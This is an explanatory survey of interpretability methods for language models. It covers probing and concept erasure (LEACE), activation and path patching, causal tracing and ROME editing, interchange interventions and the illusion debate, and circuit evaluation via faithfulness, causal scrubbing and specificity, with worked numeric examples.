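1. Record BERT's last-layer activations for many words and label each word with a property, such as its part of speech.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
3. Erase the directions that the probe uses.
4. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until a probe does hardly better than always giving the most common label.
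5. Let BERT choose its words from the edited activations, and compare its accuracy with the original.

Any edit might do some damage, so the researchers also erased the same number of random directions for comparison. As a second control, they gave the erased labels back to BERT as a separate set of numbers and retrained the final step. If accuracy recovers, losing the property can account for the damage; otherwise, the edit also removed something else.

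The table gives all scores in percent. Before any erasure, BERT named about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Directions erased | Probe | Most common label | Words right: random directions erased | Words right: property erased | Words right: labels given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.00 | 11.44 | 12.31 | 7.05 | 73.78 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.50 | 13.22 | 56.47 | 12.31 | 92.68 |
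| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.34 | 31.76 | 89.65 | 61.92 | 97.26 |
| Type of name (person, place) | 133 | 93.53 | 86.09 | 92.56 | 83.14 | 96.06 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.12 | 59.25 | 93.75 | 94.21 | 96.96 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.09 | 58.51 | 93.86 | 94.32 | 96.93 |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase far better than guessing, but erasing that information did not lower the model's accuracy. Erasing the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while erasing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than five. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the results for phrases are enough to show that a probe can read a property that the next step doesn't use.

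The result for grammatical role is much less informative. Erasing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations leaves only 30 dimensions, and erasing random directions did nearly as much damage. Restoring the labels did not fully repair the damage. The recovered scores above 94% are also harder to interpret, because retraining with the extra labels raises accuracy by three or four points even when nothing has been erased.

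### Erasing at different layers

BERT's input in that experiment included the words it had to predict, which is why it got 94% right. When Elazar and colleagues hid each word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57%. Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech then lowered it to 33%, while erasing random directions lowered it only to 55%. Accuracy fell most for small grammatical words. It dropped from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, the edited model predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of".

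After the last layer, the network only has to choose a word, so the results for phrases show that this choice doesn't need phrase boundaries. Earlier layers might already have used them. When the researchers erased boundaries from earlier layers and hid the words, the losses were greatest in the middle of the network, at layers 5 to 7.

Later layers can recover information erased from earlier ones. With the words visible, the researchers erased part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, then trained probes on the layers after it. These probes scored only 6 to 13 points lower than on the intact network. The erasure had removed only what a linear probe could read, and the later layers evidently recovered much of it from what remained. A small effect on the output can therefore mean either that the model doesn't use the property or that it still has the information in another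 form.

### A smaller edit

Erasing hundreds of directions to remove one property is likely to remove other things too. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a much smaller edit is enough. If every class has the same average activation, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the activations. This holds for any convex loss, including the usual ones. A linear probe's average output depends only on the average activation, so if nouns and verbs have the same average activation, the probe's average output is the same for both. The converse is also true, so an eraser has to make the averages equal and needn't do anything more.

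Many edits would make them equal. The method, which is also called LEACE, selects the one that changes the activations least on average:

*edited activation = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)*

Here μ is the overall average. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions in which the class averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

Suppose each word is represented by two numbers, which average (5, 3) for nouns and (1, 3) for verbs. With equally many of each, the overall mean μ is (3, 3). If the two numbers are uncorrelated, LEACE sets the first to 3 for every word, so (6, 4) becomes (3, 4). If the first number tends to be 0.5 higher when the second is 1 higher, LEACE sets the first to the value predicted from the second, so (6, 4) becomes (3.5, 4). Either way, nouns and verbs end up with the same average, but the second edit is smaller and preserves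 the relation between the two numbers.

The guarantee doesn't rule out every way of telling the classes apart. Suppose that after the edit three nouns have the values 2, 2 and 5, and three verbs all have the value 3. Both classes average 3, but the rule "3 means verb" still separates them perfectly. Even ranking the words by this number reveals some information about their class, because the noun is lower in two-thirds of the noun-verb pairs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about AUROC, which measures ranking.

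*LEACE* repeats the BERT experiment with 18 parts of speech. A probe could still identify the part of speech better than chance after the older method removed 360 dimensions, but LEACE reduced it to chance by removing 17. The results also differ on where BERT uses the information. The older method did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE did the most at layer 11. The effect at layer 6 may have come from other information that the larger edit destroyed.

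In a further experiment, researchers erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, which a classifier then used to predict people's professions. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap in how well the classifier recognised men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, so the classifier had relied partly on gender. After the researchers retrained it on the edited activations, the gap rose again to 0.158. One possible reason is that the activations for men and women can have the same average over all biographies but different averages among nurses or surgeons. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes between removing a difference overall and removing it within each group that matters for the task.

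### Erasing from every layer

Later layers can recover erased information, so *LEACE* also erases part-of-speech information from the input to every layer. Each edit has to account for the earlier ones, so the researchers calculated and applied the edit for the first layer, ran the edited activations through that layer, and then calculated the next edit. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an earlier erasure method that doesn't adjust for correlations between the numbers in an activation.

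| Model | Intact | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The researchers take this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on parts of speech. They add that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate that reliance.

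LEACE may overestimate it too. The last column gives the loss from predicting every token by its overall frequency, without looking at the context. After the edit, three of the four Pythia models, including Pythia-12B, did worse than this. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use word frequencies, so the edit must have disrupted these networks more generally. The LLaMA models' losses stayed below this baseline, so they are better evidence. *LEACE* calls for tests on much narrower properties than parts of speech.

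### Record, insert, measure, normalise

Erasure requires labelled examples of a property. Activation patching requires only a pair of inputs that differ in that property, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The inputs should have the same number of tokens, so that each activation has a counterpart in the other run. To test one component:

1. **Record.** Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save the component's activation.
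2. **Insert.** Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but replace the component's activation with the saved one. Later components compute as usual from there.
3. **Measure.** Subtract the logit of "Rome" from the logit of "Paris". Do the same for both prompts without a patch.
4. **Normalise.** Divide the change that the patch caused by the whole difference between the two unpatched runs.

With invented numbers, the measurements might look like this:

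| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Colosseum | 9 | 15 | −6 |
| Colosseum, with an activation from the Eiffel Tower | 12 | 13 | −1 |
| Eiffel Tower, with an activation from the Colosseum | 14 | 11 | 3 |

Zhang and Nanda give the normalised score as

*score = (patched difference − altered difference) ÷ (original difference − altered difference)*

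Here, the original is the Eiffel Tower run and the altered one is the Colosseum run, so the score is (−1 + 6) ÷ (4 + 6) = 0.5. The patch recovered half of the preference for "Paris", although the model would still answer "Rome". A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. A component that works against the right answer can have a negative score.

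The last row of the table shows the reverse patch, into the intact run (noising). It removes (4 − 3) ÷ 10, or 0.1, of the preference, so the model keeps most of the preference without this activation. Yet denoising shows that the same activation is enough to restore half of the preference. Both results can be true if another component carries the same information.

Replacing the residual stream at every position after any one layer always gives a score of 1, because the rest of the model then receives exactly what it had in the Eiffel Tower run. Patches become informative when they replace only one position or component.

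The pair of inputs determines what the test can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a sentence about John and Mary in which John is the giver, so the right answer is "Mary", the second name. If the altered sentence mentions Mary first and makes her the giver, the answer changes to "John", which is still the second name. Patching then finds components that carry the name itself. If the altered sentence keeps the order "John and Mary" but makes Mary the giver, the answer is "John", now the first name, and patching also finds components that carry the position. Comparing the two experiments helps to separate the two kinds of component.

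A component can affect the output directly or through a later component. Researchers distinguish these cases with **path patching**, which sends the inserted activation to one chosen later component and the normal activation to all the others.

### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used patching to look for where a language model recalls facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, **causal tracing**, damages a prompt instead of pairing it with another. GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less probable, and then restored the original activations at one position and layer at a time.

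Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at just layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Activations near the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model is about to answer there.

To see which components were responsible, they restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention heads separately. Restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the name recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. In another test, they restored the residual stream at an early layer but held the later MLP outputs at that position to their values from the damaged run. Restoring the early layers then lost its effect, so restoring the name helped only if the middle MLP blocks could process it.

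Meng and colleagues proposed that these blocks work like a lookup table that takes in a name and outputs facts about the person or thing it refers to, and that attention heads later carry those facts to the end of the prompt.

### Writing a new fact into a layer

They tested this idea by editing the weights of one MLP block. Their method treats part of the block as a memory that turns a key, which represents the subject, into a value, which represents what the model recalls about it. A simplified version of the edit is

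*new weights = old weights + (wanted value − current value) × key ÷ (sum of the squares of the key's numbers)*

Suppose the weights are (3, 1) and the key for "Space Needle" is (1, 2). The value is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, which leads to "Seattle". To get 10, which leads to "Paris", the formula adds (10 − 5) × (1, 2) ÷ 5 = (1, 2) to the weights. The new weights are (4, 3), and the new value is 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 10. Another subject, with the key (2, −1), has the value 5 both before and after the edit. The real method, ROME, also accounts for which keys are common in text, so that the edit disturbs them less.

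In a test that inserted false facts into GPT-2 XL, ROME always made the new answer more probable than the old one for the original prompt, and did so 96.4% of the time when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the model preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of a vaccine but did not describe his fellow physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor. On average, edits carried over best to other wordings when made in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, close to the location that tracing had identified. The researchers took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

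### The best place to edit is somewhere else

This claim can hold on average over many facts but fail for individual ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues therefore traced 652 facts one by one in GPT-J, a larger model, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). ROME and a related method edit layers in the range 4–9, but tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, such as in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

Hase and colleagues tested whether editing a fact works best at the layers where tracing locates it, as it should if the fact is stored there. They edited each fact at several layers and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved. At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the score, and adding the tracing result raised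 this to 94.8%.

Those percentages are less dramatic than they look because the average edit score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But when the researchers repeated the comparison with other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, the layer explained much less of the variation, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit imitated it, by training the model to give the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject. Even then, choosing an early or middle layer regardless of the trace worked better.

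The editing formula suggests why. If the weights in the example had been (0, 0), so that the layer stored nothing, the formula would have added (2, 4), and the value would again have been 10. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer *can* hold an association strong enough to override the others, but not that it held the old one before the edit.

### What is left of "stored there"

Tracing results are still evidence that MLP blocks in the early and middle layers help the model recall facts when processing the last token of a name. Hase and colleagues accept this, and the test that held the MLP outputs at their damaged values supports it.

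The evidence for a narrow location is weaker. The method often restores several neighbouring layers at once, and Zhang and Nanda found that this produces a more pronounced peak than restoring single layers and adding up the effects. They also tried replacing the subject with another, such as "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum", instead of adding random noise. In GPT-2 XL, the peak in the middle layers was then much less clear, while noise produced a peak two to five times as high. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings, and saw signs of this in GPT-2 small, where an attention head that usually detects a repeated name mostly stopped doing so.

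It is also unclear what a stored "fact" would be. Meng and colleagues note that changing the model's answer about where the Space Needle is doesn't change its answer about Seattle's famous landmark, which requires a second edit. This fits an association from a name to an answer better than a single record used for any question about the two. So it is reasonable to say that certain layers contribute to recalling Seattle after "Space Needle", but not that the fact is stored only in layer 15.

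### Swapping one variable

Patching a whole component swaps everything it carries, but researchers with a specific algorithm in mind may want to swap just one of that algorithm's variables. For the sentences about John and Mary, an algorithm might first compute an intermediate variable, whether the name that occurs only once came first or second, and then copy the name from that position.

To test whether a network works this way, a researcher looks for a direction *v* in the activations that represents the position, and patches only along it:

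*patched activation = activation on input B + (extent of A along v − extent of B along v) × v*

Suppose the right answer for sentence A is its second name, and the right answer for sentence B is its first. If *v* represents position, the patched network should answer with the second name in B. The **interchange intervention accuracy** is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that trying every pair of inputs is usually impractical, so researchers estimate the accuracy from random pairs.

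Researchers don't know *v* in advance, so they use a method called distributed alignment search, which adjusts the direction step by step by gradient descent to raise this accuracy. The method can find a variable that is spread over many neurons, which patching single neurons would miss. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) mention earlier work with the language model Alpaca that reached around 85% accuracy even on inputs unlike those used for the search.

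### A direction the network doesn't normally use

A search that rewards a direction for changing the output may find one that the network never uses for this purpose. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input *x* to the output through three neurons:

- H1 = *x*
- H2 = 0
- H3 = *x*
- output = 0 × H1 + 2 × H2 + 1 × H3

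H1 carries the input but has no effect on the output. H2 could change the output, but it is always 0. Only H3 transmits the input to the output. The table shows the results of running the network on an input of 1 and patching in activations recorded on an input of 5.

| What the researcher patches | H1 | H2 | H3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| All of H1 and H2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
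| Only the direction that combines H1 and H2 equally | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the output changes to 5 as if the direction carried the input. The two activations differ by 4 in H1 and are the same in H2. The patch splits this difference equally between the two neurons, adding 2 to each, which switches on H2. A search could return this direction as easily as H3, because both give perfect results.

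Makelov and colleagues argue that this is likely to happen in MLP blocks between two components that communicate. In such a block, many activation patterns vary with the input but have no effect on the block's output, and others could affect the output but normally stay constant. In GPT-2 small, they searched an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task and found a direction that appeared to encode the name's position.

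They also connect this to editing, since a patch along one direction is approximately equivalent to a ROME-style edit of the weights. Such an edit can therefore work by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. That would explain why Hase and colleagues could change facts in layers where tracing didn't find them.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion", partly because of how Makelov and colleagues test for it. The test repeats the patch using only the part of the direction that can affect the output, and checks whether the effect shrinks. In the toy network, the output weights are (0, 2, 1), and this part of H3's direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject even H3, the neuron that actually determines the output.

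However, this figure depends on the length of the readable part, which Makelov and colleagues rescale to 1. In this network, that removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues say rescaling would increase it. After rescaling, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the activation, which raises the output by 2 × 1.6 + 0.8 = 4, to 5. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because its readable part points the same way. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the test can distinguish good directions from bad ones.

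More generally, they argue that neurons normally vary in ways that later weights ignore, so a direction that really represents something will often include some of this variation. Both groups also note another way to describe the misleading direction. A network that computes *x* − *x* + *x* copies its input, but it could also be said to contain two extra copies of *x* that cancel out. A patch that changes only one of these extra copies reveals a real property of the network. Makelov and colleagues consider this description possible but implausible as a general account, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

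The disagreement is partly about what patching is meant to show. The direction that combines H1 and H2 is enough to show that a patch can control the output, but only H3 explains how the network normally produces its output, because H2 is 0 on every input.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2 small. The directions found in MLP layers had an interchange intervention accuracy of only 0.0% to 4.2%, although the model gets 91.6% of the sentences right. They regard this as a failed search rather than a misleading success. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the logit difference between the names fell. A fall from 3 to 0.5 is a drop of 83%, but the model still gives the same answer. The low accuracy makes the example less alarming for studies that report 85% accuracy, but the toy network shows that even 100% would not be proof.

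In the third row of the table, patching all of H1 and H2 did nothing, although patching one direction within them changed the output completely. A researcher who finds a powerful direction in a component should therefore also patch the whole component. If that has no effect, the direction may depend on a pathway that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues found that directions in the residual stream are less prone to this problem. They confirmed one such direction, for the position of the name, with further experiments on how the model uses it.

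### Maps that fit any algorithm

A direction is a very simple way to match activations to a variable. Networks may also represent variables in more complicated ways, but capturing these by allowing any **map** between the activations and the algorithm's variables is too permissive. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted map can match any neural network to any algorithm.

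As an extreme example, suppose that a layer has a different activation for every input. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input from the activation and calculate any variable in the algorithm. When the researcher swaps the variable, the map can select an activation that makes the rest of the network give the predicted answer. The accuracy is 100%, but the map is carrying out the algorithm, so the result isn't evidence of how the network computes its answer.

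Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this, but the search can then miss a variable that the network uses but represents nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow for a better fit. A high score can therefore be interpreted only if we know what kind of map achieved it. Running the same search on networks with random weights, as in the dead-salmon tests, gives an idea of how much of the score the map could have achieved without the network's training.

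## Running a part of the network on its own

Removing a component tests whether a behaviour depends on it. The reverse experiment keeps a proposed circuit, neutralises everything else, and checks whether the behaviour survives:

1. Choose a task and list the components in the proposed circuit.
2. Run the model on the task's inputs, but replace the activation of every component outside the circuit with a value that carries no information about the right answer.
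3. Compare the output with the intact model's output.

The other components usually stay in place and supply these neutral values, so the circuit doesn't run entirely on its own. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) instead extracted circuits from GPT-2 small as separate models. They worked from the last layer to the first, ablating each component and deleting it if the output hardly changed. In some versions they left a constant in its place, which has the same effect as mean ablation. The resulting models had up to 82.77% fewer parameters. They warn that simply deleting everything outside a circuit found by earlier automatic methods gives disastrous results. One likely reason is that later layers depend on the constants that the deleted components supplied.

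### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, judged a circuit by three criteria. **Faithfulness** is how closely the circuit's performance matches the whole model's:

*faithfulness = average logit difference with only the circuit working ÷ average logit difference of the whole model × 100%*

If the whole model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3, faithfulness is 75%. The score is above 100% if the circuit's logit difference is larger than the whole model's, and negative if the circuit gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one.

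A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses. Suppose heads A and B can each produce a logit difference of 4, and having both adds nothing. A circuit that contains only A is then 100% faithful. **Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when a researcher removes the same set of components, *K*, from both:

*incompleteness for K = |logit difference of the circuit without K − logit difference of the model without K|*

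Removing A leaves the circuit with 0 and the model with 4, because B still works. The incompleteness is 4, so the circuit fails.

**Minimality** means that the circuit contains no unnecessary components. When testing whether a component is necessary, the researcher can remove others first, because removing only A or only B from a circuit that contains both has no effect. Once A is gone, removing B lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0, so B belongs in the circuit.

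### The circuit for John and Mary

Wang and colleagues applied these criteria to GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary in which John is the giver and "Mary" is the right answer. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The model's average logit difference between the two names was 3.56, and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. This comparison ignores all other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on the task, presumably because any other continuation counts as an error.

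A simple method solves the task: note the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that seem to do this. (A workshop abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* counts 28.)

| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads | 9 | Detect that "John" appears twice and signal where it first appeared |
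| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the name they attend to, normally "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

The researchers worked backwards from the output with path patching. They replaced one head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution in a version of the sentence with three unrelated names. Patching three of the heads greatly lowered the logit difference, and the researchers called these heads name movers. On average, the name movers gave 59% of their attention to "Mary". To check that they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the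 top five results over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Patching the paths into the name movers then revealed the four heads that steer their attention. Patching the paths into those four revealed the heads that detect the repetition. When the researchers ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added the eight most influential of these to the circuit as backups. ("Reading a null or surprising result" covers this kind of self-repair.)

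To test the whole circuit, the researchers replaced the activation of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three different names. The original sentences each repeat a name, so averaging over them would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. The average they used still carries the information that a name comes next, so the test covers how the model chooses between two names but not how it determines that a name should come next.

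Wang and colleagues also left every MLP block working. When all the MLP blocks after the first were ablated, the model could no longer do the task, so the 26 heads aren't sufficient on their own. They describe the circuit as 1.1% of the model, but they count each head separately at each position in the sentence and leave out the MLP blocks. Counted once each, the 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144 heads.

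### How the circuit scored

The circuit's logit difference was 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the whole model, so its faithfulness (the ratio of the two) was 87%. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit. This may be partly because it lacked the negative name movers, which lower the correct name's logit.

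The smaller circuit did worse on completeness. When the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups, the full circuit still behaved much like the model, but the smaller one performed far worse than the model. They then added heads to *K* one at a time to make the incompleteness as large as possible. It reached 3.09 for the full circuit, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference, and was about as high for the smaller one. The 26 heads therefore don't account for everything the model does when some of its parts are missing.

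The circuit passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low. Removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its normal value once the researchers had removed a suitable set of other heads. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared six published circuits, including this one, with random alternatives. In two of the six, they could remove 20% of the connections between components with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

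The explanation also led to a correct prediction. If the model discards whichever name appears twice, repeating both names should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. They acknowledge that someone could have devised this test without knowing the circuit.

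### The same circuit measured differently

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, compared seven studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then tested the John-and-Mary circuit in several ways, varying, among other things, whether they ablated whole components or only **edges**, the connections from one component to a later one.

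| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Replace activations by resampling instead of with the mean | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate at every position in the sentence, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the mean from more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that begin with the repeated name | Higher |
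| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues specified which heads feed into which others and at which positions, so ablating the remaining edges at those positions is the closest test of their explanation. The median score on this test was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that seeing such a result would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

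The order of averaging matters because the model's logit difference is small on some sentences. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. In the real data, a few sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the whole model's logit difference is close to zero. Scores also varied widely among more ordinary sentences. The 87% therefore describes average behaviour, with sentences where the circuit's logit difference exceeds the model's offsetting others where it falls short.

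Changing the ablation method can also change what the circuit has to explain. With zero ablation, for example, the circuit would also have to signal that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task, and that nobody can say which circuit is best for a set of prompts without specifying the method.

### Resampling whatever an explanation calls irrelevant

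A circuit is a list of parts, but researchers usually also claim to know what each part computes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test both claims together. An explanation of a network implies that certain activations are interchangeable, so **causal scrubbing** swaps all of these at random and checks whether the behaviour persists.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and answers "yes" or "no". According to the explanation, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D gives the answer "yes" if either is. Component C and the third number don't matter. To test this on the input (5, 6, 7):

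1. Pick another input for which the explanation also predicts "yes", such as (8, 0, 4). D's output should be equivalent for both.
2. Look at what A and B should detect in the new input. The 8 is above 3, so take A's activation from any input whose first number is above 3. The 0 is not, so take B's from any input whose second number is 3 or less.
3. A should depend only on the first number, so replace the other two numbers in its input with random ones. Do the same for the first and third numbers in B's input.
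4. Take C's activation from a random input.
5. Let D use these activations, and check whether the answer is still "yes".

Researchers repeat this many times and average the loss. In the first of Redwood's experiments, a score of 100% means the loss is the same as the intact model's, and 0% means it is as high as with shuffled labels.

That experiment used a small transformer that decides whether the brackets in a sequence are balanced. The explanation was that two heads check whether the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening brackets as closing ones, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. The score was 88% when the researchers added an account of how the first two heads work, 84% when they added an account of the third, and 72% when they added both. More detailed explanations permit more swaps, so a vague explanation can score higher than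 a precise one.

They also studied induction heads, which help continue repeated text by raising the probability of "B" after "A B … A". The first explanation recovered only 35% of the performance. When they let information flow through more pathways and refined their account of some of the heads, the score rose to 86%. Part of this rise is expected, because an explanation that allows more pathways rules out fewer influences.

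The method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It can also overrate an explanation that leaves out harmful components, such as the negative name movers, because random swaps disrupt their effect.

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote Redwood Research's post, later commented that the method had given mediocre results for the John-and-Mary task, and that negative results like these had led the team to abandon interpretability research. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size. Another comment on the post mentions successes on very small networks, including one that does modular arithmetic.

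### Six tasks and five models

A circuit can be faithful even if its parts are needed for nearly everything the model does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore measured specificity, along with **consistency**, which is the extent to which the same parts recur from one example of a task to the next. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: two versions each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, and one Qwen3 model. The six tasks were:

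- adding two-digit numbers;
- evaluating true-or-false expressions;
- the John-and-Mary task;
- multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects described in the prompt;
- easy science questions;
- hard science questions.

Patching every part separately would have taken too long, so Li and Subramani estimated the effect with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both multiply the change in a part's activation between a normal and an altered input by the slope of the output with respect to that activation, but they calculate the slope differently. The researchers selected the top 10% of parts for each of 1,000 examples per task. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of its examples.

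*reuse = average over examples of (selected parts that are in the task's circuit ÷ all selected parts)*

If 21 of an example's 24 selected parts are in the task's circuit, its reuse is 87.5%. To measure specificity, the researchers set each circuit to zero and tested the model on 200 new examples of each task:

*specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other five circuits*

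They did all this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts, and once with single neurons from the MLP blocks. The fourth column compares the accuracy of each circuit with that of an equal number of random parts of the same type, both as percentages of normal accuracy.

| Parts | Method | Median reuse (%) | Extra damage compared with random parts (%) | Specificity gap (points) | Gap with mean ablation (points) |
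|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6 | 56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and blocks | RelP | 78.4 | 11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9 | 49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5 | 50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Circuits of heads and blocks recur across examples, but ablating another task's circuit does almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. For RelP, the difference in damage averaged 5.4 points, almost entirely because of the two Gemma models, where it was over 13 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but they contain only a small fraction of the neurons selected for any one example.

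The John-and-Mary task was an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani repeated the test in one Gemma model with features from sparse autoencoders. Removing the features that recurred in at least half of the examples again had no effect on accuracy, while removing each example's own top features made the right name far less probable. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features selecting the name differ between examples. Across all six tasks, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

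The two search methods also selected different parts for a circuit. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either. For heads and blocks, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

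### Is a circuit "the mechanism"?

Calling a circuit "the mechanism" for a task suggests that the model uses it on every example, that it is specific to the task, and that another sound method would find mostly the same parts. The circuits in this study generally fail at least one of these conditions. Deleting a circuit to remove one ability will probably damage others.

A defender can reply that whole MLP blocks are too coarse for a fair test. Each Gemma model has only 26 of them, and its EAP-IG circuits have about 24 parts, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Any two such circuits must therefore overlap heavily, whatever the tasks, and too few blocks are left to form a random set of the same type. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks share 14 of the 28 blocks, so ablating any of these circuits disables at least half of the model's MLP blocks. That could easily ruin performance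 on every task, as removing a few crucial weights did, even if the tasks use different mechanisms.

Li and Subramani partly answer this objection by separating the parts two circuits share from the parts only one of them has. For most tasks, ablating the parts exclusive to the task's circuit reduced performance on the other tasks at least as much as on the task itself. The exception was addition, where the exclusive parts accounted for 95% of the accuracy, but removing them lowered accuracy on the other tasks by only 25%.

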